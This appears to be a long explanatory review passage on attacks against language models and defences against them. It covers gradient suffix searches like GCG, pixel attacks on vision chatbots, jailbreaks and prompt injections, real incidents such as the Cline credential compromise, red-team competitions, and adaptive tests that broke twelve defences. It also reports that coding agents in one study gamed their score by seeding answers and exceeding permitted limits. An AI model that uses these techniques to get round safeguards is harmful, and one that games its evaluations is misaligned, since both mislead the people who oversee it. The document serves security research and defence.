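The researchers took a fragment of text from Wikipedia, such as the word "Barack", which the small early language model GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama". They placed every possible token sequence of a fixed length before the fragment, or a million random ones if there were too many to try, and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. A few sequences change the result. For example, if the sequence opens a bracket, GPT-2 may close it after "Barack" instead of writing "Obama". The researchers chose the rarest continuation, which occurred about once in a million sequences, as the target. They then tested whether the attack algorithms ARCA and GBDA could find a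 sequence that produced it.

| Tokens the method could use, relative to the known solution | Tasks solved by ARCA | Tasks solved by GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

The tasks were designed so that brute force solves all of them. If a method misses almost nine in ten of the solutions known to exist, its failure to find an attack cannot show that a chatbot is safe. The two methods were designed for an easier task, though, in which the attacker's tokens come directly before the words to be controlled. Here a fixed fragment separated them from those words, just as the marker that opens the model's turn separates a user's message from the reply.

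The test used only GPT-2, because the brute-force search would have taken too much compute on a larger model, and its targets were harmless. It therefore doesn't directly measure how many inputs would force harmful replies from Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find such inputs, and GCG confirmed this the same year.

### Images fed to chatbots that can see

Another reason for Carlini and colleagues' conjecture was that many chatbots accept images as well as text. In the open models of 2023, one network turned the image into lists of numbers, another converted these into the form the language model uses for tokens, and the result went into the context alongside the words. Every stage has a gradient, so an attacker with the weights can calculate how each pixel affects the probability of the desired reply and adjust the pixels in small steps to raise it.

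Researchers attacked three open designs that combine an image network with a language model: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and MiniGPT-4, the last in two versions. Starting from an image of random noise, they ran projected gradient descent for at most 500 steps to make the model as likely as possible to begin its reply with toxic text. The attack succeeded in every case on every model. In one demonstration, a user asked for a vile letter to a neighbour. The model wrote a polite one, but produced a string of abuse when an attack image was in its context.

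The images also changed very little, although the attack did not limit the size of the changes. The mean Euclidean distance from the starting image ranged from 0.86 for LLaVA to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a distance of 3.91 corresponds to a typical change of about 2.6 brightness steps out of 255 per value. An attacker needs to hide the changes only if they want someone else to upload the image.

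The image attack and GCG both ran for up to 500 steps and computed one gradient per step, but GCG then also ran the model 512 times in each step. If a gradient takes as much computation as three ordinary runs, which is a common rule of thumb, a full GCG search takes about 170 times as much computation as the longest image attack on a model of the same size.

The discreteness of text may not explain the whole gap, because the two attacks also differ in the number of possible inputs and in the task. Choosing 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 amounts to about 300 bits of information, while an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with each value free to move by up to eight steps in either direction, offers about 600,000 bits. The solvable tests required GPT-2 to produce a one-in-a-million token, whereas the image attack was meant to make chatbots produce toxic phrases.

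A closer comparison is an attack on the text positions that can use arbitrary numbers instead of those that represent real tokens. Carlini and colleagues point out that language models are weak against such attacks, which suggests that text attacks are hard because they are restricted to real tokens. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of discreteness, because a position that holds thousands of arbitrary numbers can also carry far more information than the 15 bits of a token. The distinction matters little to a defender. The image attacks prove that some input can still produce the harmful replies after alignment training, but not that a typed message can. Proving that required a successful search through text.

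### How much the gradient contributes

Researchers have since published dozens of variants of GCG, mostly tested under different conditions. Ben-Tov and Sharif's software framework TROPT gives such methods a common interface, so users can change the search algorithm and keep everything else the same. They used it to compare 14 methods on four open models, the newest being Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. They ran each method on 15 harmful requests from three random starting points, with roughly the computing budget of one original GCG run. For each request and starting point, they ranked the methods by the lowest loss reached, then averaged the ranks.

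HotFlip, the oldest method, came last. It picks the token with the best linear estimate without running the model to check, which is the mistake of choosing "stone" in the toy vocabulary. GCG had an average rank of about 4.5, and RAL, which fills its shortlist using random numbers instead of the gradient, averaged about 5. A gap that small could easily be chance, so most of GCG's strength seems to come from running the model on many candidates and keeping the best.

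The gradient probably still helps. PAL, which RAL derives from, does use it and had the best average rank, about 3. But PAL also tests 128 candidates per step to RAL's 32, so the gradient may not explain the whole difference. Average ranks also don't show how far apart the losses were. The order is fairly reliable, though, because ranking the methods by how harmful the replies were gave a similar result.

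A search without gradients does not need the model's weights, but RAL still needs the probability the model assigns to each token of the target, which a hosted chatbot that returns only its replies does not reveal. Withholding these probabilities does not make the chatbot safe, because an attacker may not need a search. On Gemma-3-12B, Ben-Tov and Sharif placed harmful requests in a template that another research group had written by hand in ordinary language, and used twenty exclamation marks as the suffix. The average success score was 72%, compared with 2% for the same suffix without the template. Optimising the suffix in the template for one request at a time added at most about 6 points.

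### Search algorithms designed by AI agents

Small changes to a search can matter so much that it is worth trying many of them, and AI agents can now do this without supervision. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of 33 published methods with their results, a scoring program and a fixed computing budget, and asked them for a better method. In each round, the agent studied the earlier results, wrote a new search algorithm, ran it and read the score. The agents did not write attack texts themselves.

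In the main exercise, an algorithm must find a 15-token input that makes a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. As in the tasks with known solutions, the researchers knew that a solution existed, because an instruction to repeat the ten tokens fits within 15 tokens. The random targets have no meaning that an algorithm could exploit, so the score depends only on the quality of the search.

Over 100 rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the loss on the practice targets to 0.12, while the best published method reached only 1.70 after 100 rounds of automatic tuning. On targets not used in development, the losses were 0.26 and 2.45. The winning algorithm was a continuous relaxation that combined two variants of an existing method. The TROPT comparison did not include that method, so the low ranks of GBDA and PEZ there may not hold for continuous relaxations in general. Gradients can evidently be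 very useful for text if the algorithm converts mixtures back to real tokens well.

The researchers then ran the algorithm on Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers had trained it to ignore instructions in the untrusted part of its context. The goal was to make the model output the single word "Hacked" instead of answering the user. The new algorithm succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best earlier method, again after tuning, succeeded on 82%. The algorithm carried over to Meta-SecAlign, but it still needed white-box access to that model to produce each suffix. Forcing one word is also easier than forcing a long harmful answer.

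The agents made most of their progress by recombining published methods and adjusting settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a stuck search. When Claude started from GCG alone, with internet access but without the library, its best loss was 2.12. Agents also gamed the score. GPT-5.5 started its search from the ten target tokens, which fit into the input. This lowers the loss without improving the algorithm, and the researchers excluded that version. In a separate run against a model that filters harmful requests, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to exceed the permitted suffix length and pick favourable random starting points. These tricks lowered the loss in development but did not help on new targets.

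### Attack images without gradients, and transfer

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can still estimate the gradient for an image by running the model. Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, add a faint random pattern to the image, subtract the same pattern from the original, and run the model on both versions. The difference between the two losses shows whether a step along the pattern helps and how steeply the loss changes. They repeat this with new patterns, for up to 50,000 model runs in total. The method has no direct counterpart for tokens because they cannot change by a tiny amount as pixels can.

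With no limit on the size of the change, the resulting images made InstructBLIP comply with 83 of 100 harmful requests, LLaVA with 73 and MiniGPT-4 with 60. All three are older open models with weak safeguards. In a separate test with ordinary images, MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to between 20% and 50% of requests, depending on the category. Each adversarial image took 10 to 30 hours to build on one graphics processor. The attack also needs the probability the model assigns to specific harmful sentences, so it again requires more access than chatbot users normally have, despite being called "black-box".

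An attacker without that access depends on transfer from another model. In 2023, Zou and colleagues built several GCG suffixes on Vicuna and a related open model, and counted a request as answered if any of the suffixes worked. Over 388 harmful requests, the success rate was 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. They suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which would fit the finding of Mądry and colleagues that attack images transfer better between similar classifiers. The transfer rate began to fall in the second half of a 500-step search, as the suffix became too specific to the models it was built on.

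The evidence for images fed to chatbots is thinner and mixed. Guan and colleagues report success rates of up to 64% when they moved images built on MiniGPT-4 to other models. They also show an image built with full access to the gradients that worked on MiniGPT-4 but failed on LLaVA. The models are few and closely related, and two of them, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, share a language model, Vicuna-13B. These results don't show whether an image built on an open model would work on a current commercial assistant.

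## Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Attackers also write inputs by hand in ordinary language, such as the template that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested on Gemma-3-12B. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to break the rules of its developer or of the operator that runs the service. For example, a user might wrap a request for a phishing email in a story to get past a refusal. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, who plants text where an assistant will read it. The assistant takes the text as an instruction and does something its user did not ask for. For example, an attacker might hide a line in a web page that tells assistants to forward their users' mail.

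Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, complained that many people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Some researchers also distinguish the two by something other than who the attacker is. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to obtain content that the model's safety training taught it to refuse. They define a prompt injection by its mechanism, in which the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an operator or a user. On these definitions, a customer who talks a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor has carried out a prompt injection, because the bot broke only the shop's rules. If we classify attacks by attacker instead, it is a jailbreak, because the customer is the user. Classifying by attacker has the practical advantage of identifying whose text the assistant should distrust and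 whose wishes it should protect.

### Cases near the boundary

Suppose a user copies a paragraph from a website into a chat without noticing that it contains an instruction to the chatbot. This is a prompt injection because a third party wrote the instruction and the user does not want it obeyed, even though the user sent it. That is consistent with the vendors' guidelines that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, which give text quoted inside a user's message no more authority than a web page. The chatbot may still be unable to tell typed text from pasted text. After OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, researchers showed that a few words hidden in a clipboard link could manipulate the browser's assistant (Fortune, 2025).

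Whether a piece of text is an injection depends partly on what the user asked for. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, imagine a document that tells the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. The assistant should treat that sentence as content if the user asked for a summary, but as a legitimate command if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions.

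Whether a role-play counts as a jailbreak also depends on the user's intention. A user might start a crime story in which, forty messages later, a character explains how to commit a real crime in usable detail. This is a jailbreak if the user steered the story there to get the explanation, but if the user only wanted a story, the model broke its developer's rules without an attacker. The transcripts could be identical, and the developer would have the same weakness to fix. An honest question that gets a harmful answer, such as a patient's question about a dose, is neither a jailbreak nor a prompt injection, because nobody designed the input to cause the error.

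An attack can harm someone other than the party whose intentions the attacker overrides. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives an example in which a user persuades a medical assistant to open another patient's records. This is a jailbreak because the user overrides the clinic's rules, even though the victim takes no part in the conversation. *Are Chatbots A Backdoor To The Next Big Hack?* (Madgula, 2026) describes a similar real case, in which attackers hijacked prominent Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant.

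### Why safety training leaves gaps

Chatbots learn to refuse harmful requests from far less text than developers use for pretraining. Pretraining covers many languages, file formats and codes, while refusal training mostly uses requests in ordinary language. A model can therefore understand a harmful request in a form it hasn't learned to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called this mismatched generalisation in *Jailbroken*. In their clearest example, they rewrote harmful requests in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read the encoding and answered requests of a kind it refused in plain English. The problem may be worse in larger models, because they learn to read more unusual inputs and safety training has to cover them all.

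The other weakness Wei and colleagues identified is that developers train the model towards goals that can conflict: continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. An attacker can ask for something harmful and also require the reply to start with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model follows this requirement because it looks harmless, and then tends to give the harmful answer, as it does with GCG suffixes. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another of their attacks banned the words that refusals usually contain. It produced no harmful answers once they reversed the rules, so the unusual format alone could not explain its success.

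Wei and colleagues tried their attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1.3, using 32 requests from the developers' own safety tests. The new attacks got answers to all 32. These models are several generations old, and developers have since trained against the published tricks. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that six OpenAI models, including three versions of GPT-5, complied with at most 4% of harmful requests, whether plain or wrapped in standard jailbreaks.

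Ye and colleagues then tried a new attack on the same models. Many models write out private reasoning before they reply, and the attack added text to the user's message that imitated the style of this reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, it succeeded on 17% to 52% with the GPT-5 models and on more than 80% with the other three. The low success rates of older jailbreaks had mostly reflected resistance to attacks that the developers already knew.

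### Attacks over several turns

A chatbot's replies become part of its context, so a user can also influence later replies through earlier ones. A common approach is to start with harmless questions and move towards the forbidden topic, asking each time for only slightly more than the chatbot has just given. The chatbot's earlier answers make it more likely to give another of the same kind.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot answers a harmful request 1% of the time when a user asks directly. If the user instead works up to the request in four steps, and the chatbot complies with each step 80% of the time if it complied with the one before, the whole sequence succeeds with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A user who is refused can also go back one step and try another wording.

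A user can also split a task into questions that are harmless on their own, ask them in separate conversations and combine the answers outside the chatbot. No single message or reply has to break a rule, so a filter that checks messages one at a time can miss the attack. *JailBound* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark, also includes attacks that combine gradual steering with disguised wording and planted text.

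Prompt injections can also work in stages. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft's 365 Copilot through a document about Albert Einstein. The assistant summarised the document correctly, as the user had requested, then asked whether the summary was helpful. Either answer caused it to save to memory a malicious instruction that could affect later conversations. In an attack on the coding assistant Devin, two web pages each supplied half of the instructions needed to expose the user's files.

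### Instructions and data in one sequence

Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. If an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it, the model may obey.

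Developers train models to rank the sources of text in their context by authority. Typically, the developer's rules come first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's, and text from tools and web pages has no authority. The ranking works only if the model uses the markers that identify the source of each piece of text.

Ye and colleagues examined how well models keep track of these markers. They put the same passages of web text inside different markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal numbers which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then put real user messages inside the markers for tool output. In four open models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, and at most 20% that it came from a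 tool. The writing style affected the models' internal state more than the label did.

The researchers then hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages that an assistant had to summarise. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied and sometimes included a claim that the user was speaking. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts with the lowest probe scores for resemblance to a user's message, compared with 70% of those with the highest. The surrounding text could have influenced the model in other ways, but the relationship held among templates with the same claimed speaker. The probes require access to a model's internals, so only their developers can repeat this test on the largest commercial models.

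Image classifiers have no counterpart to prompt injection because they follow no instructions. The developer fixes the task in training, and every pixel is data. An attacker can make the classifier give a wrong label but can't change its task. A language model receives its task in the same sequence as its data, so whoever controls part of the sequence may be able to change the task. Unlike the correct label for an image, the correct response to a request also depends on who wrote it. An assistant should forward a file when its user asks but ignore the same request on a web page.

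A chatbot that accepts images follows instructions, so a picture of a written command can work as a prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis treat this as the same attack as a text injection. They exclude images with altered pixels but no readable instruction, such as those Carlini and colleagues used to make chatbots produce abusive text.

### What the public competitions found

The security company Gray Swan AI has run two large competitions in which members of the public competed for prize money by attacking assistants that had simulated tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on the first, held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second.

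| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | User or third party | Third party only |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

In the first competition, every model broke its rules in every type of scenario. Attacks by the user succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and attacks through planted text in 27.1%. The scenarios for the two routes differed, so part of the gap may come from the tasks. But the gap also appears within single categories. For forbidden actions, such as unauthorised purchases, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. One would expect this gap if safety training deals mainly with users' requests and protects less against instructions in documents.

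The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks for a benchmark called ART (Agent Red Teaming) and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, the rate for most models was close to 100%. These attacks had all worked before, so the figures overstate what a beginner could achieve with new ones, but they are more realistic for an attacker who collects known attacks and tries them in turn.

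Dziemian and colleagues set a harder task, in which the assistant had to carry out the harmful action and leave it out of its final reply so that the user would not notice. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cannot be compared with the 27.1% from 2025, because the models, scenarios, definition of success and method of counting all changed. The organisers made the task easier in some ways. Attackers could read the conversation in advance and knew the exact action to aim for, and most models ran without step-by-step reasoning. But each attack had only one turn, so the results do not cover gradual attacks.

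Even when only 0.5% of attempts succeed, attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in a hundred would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. In fact, all the successes against Claude Opus 4.5 came in 13 of the 37 scenarios, while attackers broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Attacks that broke a strong model often worked on other models too. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the selected attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Newer models can be harder to attack. The selected attacks worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but nobody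 had adapted them to the newer model.

Most attempts fail even when attackers are motivated. An earlier competition, LLMail-Inject, collected 208,095 distinct attacks on an email assistant. Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to it and one other competition achieved their goal. Standard benchmarks are narrower than their size suggests. AgentDojo combines ordinary tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat with a set of attacker goals. Chang and colleagues compared nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and found that most concentrate on visible, plainly worded instructions that take effect immediately. They sorted attacks by nine properties, such as whether the text is hidden or waits for a condition, and found that 13% of the possible pairings of these properties appear in none of the benchmarks.

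### Injections outside the laboratory

Prompt injections already appear on the web and in emails. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. Neither finding shows how often the injections work.

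Ordinary data fields can carry injections too. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a flaw they found while testing a bank's assistant. An attacker could send a customer €0.02 with an instruction in the payment description. When the customer later asked about recent transactions, the assistant would read the instruction and could deliver a personalised phishing message inside the bank's app. Vissers and Van hamme sell protection against such attacks, but the one they describe requires nothing unusual from the customer.

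An incident at Cline, which makes a coding assistant, had real consequences. In December 2025, the company set up a Claude-based assistant to sort the issues that anyone could file on its public code repository. The assistant could run commands, so an instruction in an issue's title could make it run an attacker's code. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the attacker could then tamper with stored files that the company's release process also used to get its publishing credentials.

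A researcher reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then deleted the wrong credential. On 17 February, someone used the remaining credential to publish a version of Cline's software that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads. Cline says that OpenClaw was not malicious and that nobody accessed user data. Cline also explains how an injection could have exposed the credential but does not reproduce the text used, and the AI Incident Database says only that the attacker "reportedly" used prompt injection.

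### Adversarial examples, social engineering or software flaws

One can treat both attacks as ordinary adversarial examples. Damianakis and Psounis write the attacker's problem as

maximise Pr[ J(R, O) = true ] over all texts x up to a given length

where R is the model's reply to a context that contains x, O is the attacker's goal, and J judges whether the reply achieves it. This is the same kind of targeted attack as the search for a chosen reply, with a judge in place of the fixed target text. The best argument for this view is that the attacks do not have to make sense. Optimised suffixes are often gibberish. When Ye and colleagues gave absurd reasons in their forged reasoning, such as the colour of the user's shirt, the attack succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible reasons. When they kept the argument but removed the style of the model's own reasoning, success fell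 from 61% to 10%. Wei and colleagues object that jailbreaks bring out an unsafe ability instead of causing an error. A jailbroken model may answer the question accurately. It has still failed at the task of deciding whether to answer, though, so the objection concerns what counts as an error more than how the attack works.

OpenAI classes prompt injection as social engineering, the manipulation of people into acting against their own or their employer's interests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email disguised as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, which stated that the assistant had permission to submit an employee's details. The attack worked half the time in tests with one particular user request. Such an email need not contain anything that looks like an attack, so filtering it out amounts to detecting a lie, often without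 the facts needed to expose it.

If persuasion is the main problem, models with better judgement should resist attacks more, but the evidence for this is mixed. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.31) between models' scores on a difficult science test and the success rate of attacks. With so few models, this could easily be chance. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted better. But attacks succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini 2.5 Pro as on Kimi K2, although the two had similar science scores.

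Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them. In both, a system executes data as an instruction. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never treats data as a command. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because language models have no equivalent separation, and developers may wrongly expect a complete fix. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own. This describes the Cline incident well, since the damage depended on the assistant's permissions, however the attacker worded the instruction. It describes jailbreaks less well because users are entitled to give instructions. Even a perfect separation of instructions from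 data would only keep the model from following instructions in a web page, and a user could still ask for something forbidden.

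## Defences against crafted inputs and how they are tested

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise their inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the past month's messages to a stranger. Most defences rely on the assistant's model, or a second model, to recognise that instruction as an attack. Others limit what the assistant can do after reading the email, in case the attack fools the model. Recognition is easier to add to an existing product, but it has a poor record against attackers who adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defences that rely on recognition in different ways.

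### How the main defences work

The easiest defence is to add instructions to the context. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers and tells the model which part to attend to. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the emails, so that the model reads the request last. Both assume an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, uses gradients to search for the added text that best prevents harmful replies to a collection of known attacks.

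A developer can also train the model on examples of attacks, as Circuit Breakers does for jailbreaks. This assumes that the model will generalize to other attacks. Research on images gives reason to doubt that, since adversarial training works there only if the developer keeps generating new attacks during training. OpenAI has moved closer to the image method. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained through self-play and uses to make its models more robust.

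StruQ and Meta-SecAlign instead train the model to rank the sources of text in its context, so that it follows instructions in one part and treats the rest as data. This assumes that the model can tell the parts apart, but Ye and colleagues' probes suggest that it may give some of the operator's authority to an email that sounds like the operator.

Classifiers are separate models, often much smaller, that screen what enters or leaves the main model. They can be added without changing the main model, but they depend on attacks looking different from ordinary text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes classifiers in both positions. Some inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Another, in the coding assistant Claude Code, blocks dangerous actions the model attempts.

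Two other defences look for the effect of an injection instead of its wording. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under test. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed an instruction in the text. MELON runs the assistant a second time with the same tool outputs but replaces the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the assistant tries to forward the messages in both runs, the instruction must have come from an email and not from the user. Both defences assume that the attacker cannot write an injection that passes the check and still works on the assistant.

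### Static and adaptive tests

In a static test, researchers collect attacks in advance and run them unchanged. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence, sees how the system responds and revises the attack. Suppose there are n attacker goals, and J(a) is 1 if the input a achieves its goal and 0 if it does not. The two tests measure

static attack success rate = (1/n) Σ J(a_g)

adaptive attack success rate = (1/n) Σ max over a in A_g of J(a)

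where the sums run over the goals g, a_g is the stored attack for a goal, and A_g is the set of inputs that the attacker tries against the defended system before running out of queries. The adaptive rate depends on the attacker's skill and budget, so even a low one doesn't prove that a defence is sound. A better attacker might try inputs outside A_g.

Results from static tests can still be useful. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, after US export controls prompted by a jailbreak, with a new classifier that blocked that jailbreak in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that the classifier works against that technique, but almost no evidence that it would work against a new one.

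The usual automated attacker is now a second language model that writes a message, reads the reply and tries again. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that such an attacker needs only black-box access and writes ordinary conversation, whereas GCG produces unreadable suffixes. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four families of automated jailbreak on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attackers that revised their messages over several rounds.

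### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks all repeat the same four steps: propose inputs, score the results, select the best inputs and update the method for proposing new ones.

The researchers used GCG as the gradient attacker, but only against RPO, because they consider gradient methods unreliable for text. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training that was given a description of the defence. It made five attempts per session, received the reply and a score after each, and ran 32 sessions per target. The researchers then trained it on the scores. The search attacker kept a pool of earlier attempts and prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro for eight improved versions at a time.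 Another model rated each result from 1 to 10, and the search could send up to 800 queries. The fourth kind of attacker was human participants in a public competition.

The researchers tested each defence against the attackers they expected to do best, so no defence faced all four. The table gives the best automated result for each defence. For the search attacks, this is the share of 80 AgentDojo scenarios in which the attack succeeded. In those tests the assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except when the defence was Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.

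| Defence | Approach | Attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Added instructions | Search | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Added instructions | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Added instructions | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training to separate instructions from data | Reinforcement learning | Every case |
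| Meta-SecAlign | Training to separate instructions from data | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret key | Reinforcement learning | Every case |
| MELON | Second run | Search | 89% |

The table does not rank the defences, because the benchmarks and the attackers' goals differ. For instance, the attacker had to make the model print a fixed word in StruQ's tests and give harmful answers in Circuit Breakers' tests.

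The successful inputs exploited assumptions behind the defences. Attackers mostly imitated the operator's instructions to fool models trained to separate instructions from data. They got past the classifiers with harmless-looking notes, such as one that presented deleting a file as routine company policy. A classifier that blocked every such note would also block many legitimate ones. The attack on Data Sentinel redefined the user's task without interfering with the secret key, so that a model asked to judge the sentiment of a message labelled it as spam or not spam instead.

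Attacks on MELON show how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. With Llama-3.3 70B as the assistant's model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON. Given the details, it soon found inputs that instructed the model to ignore the malicious instruction if the task was to write a summary. The model then followed the malicious instruction in the first run but not in the second, and the success rate rose to 95%.

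Over 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. Participants did not know whether a challenge included a defence, but they could see the assistant's reasoning and actions after each attempt. Every challenge was solved by at least one person. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacker tried, people as a group succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. The comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them may have worked on a scenario that the search attempted only once. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios on their own. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

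Automated attackers have less of an advantage over people against chatbots than against image classifiers, where a short program finds attacks far more reliably than a person can. A low success rate for an automated attacker is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a chatbot than for an image classifier.

### Two prompting defences in detail

AgentDojo comes with a fixed attack template, and a developer who tests only with it can easily be too optimistic about a defence. Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting and prompt sandwiching on four models, using both the template and their own search. Each cell gives the share of scenarios in which the template succeeded, followed by the share for the search.

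| Assistant's model | No added defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |

Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama whose extra training cut the template's success rate in the static test from 35% to 5%. Adding Spotlighting lowered it only slightly further, to 1%, and the search still succeeded against the combination in 99% of scenarios. The template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without any added defence, but the search succeeded in three scenarios out of four.

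One successful attack on prompt sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a security check that the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help against this attack, because a model that is still trying to fulfil the request can carry out the attacker's task as a step towards it.

GPT-5 Mini is a partial exception, because spotlighting reduced the search's success against it from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to defeat GPT-5 Mini too, but they have not shown this. Spotlighting had mixed results in the competition. In the one scenario that tested it, a larger share of submissions succeeded with spotlighting than without it on four of six models, but on Grok 4 the share fell from 10.9% to 2.7%. Participants made 265 successful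 attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching.

### Layers and the price of an attack

An operator could object that Nasr and colleagues mostly tested defences one at a time, while nobody relies on just one. When defences fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so two filters that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred. An attacker would then need about a hundred attempts instead of ten. But the second filter adds nothing if the same wording gets past both. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) therefore recommends combining detectors that work in different ways and use properties an attacker cannot easily fake, such as where text came from.

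In the twelve-defence study, the researchers ran MELON on both Llama and Meta-SecAlign, which provides a small test of this argument. The number of queries is the median over the scenarios where the search succeeded.

| System | Search success rate | Queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| Llama with MELON | 95% | 13 | 58% |
| Meta-SecAlign alone | 96% | 37 | 73% |
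| Meta-SecAlign with MELON | 84% | 77 | 60% |

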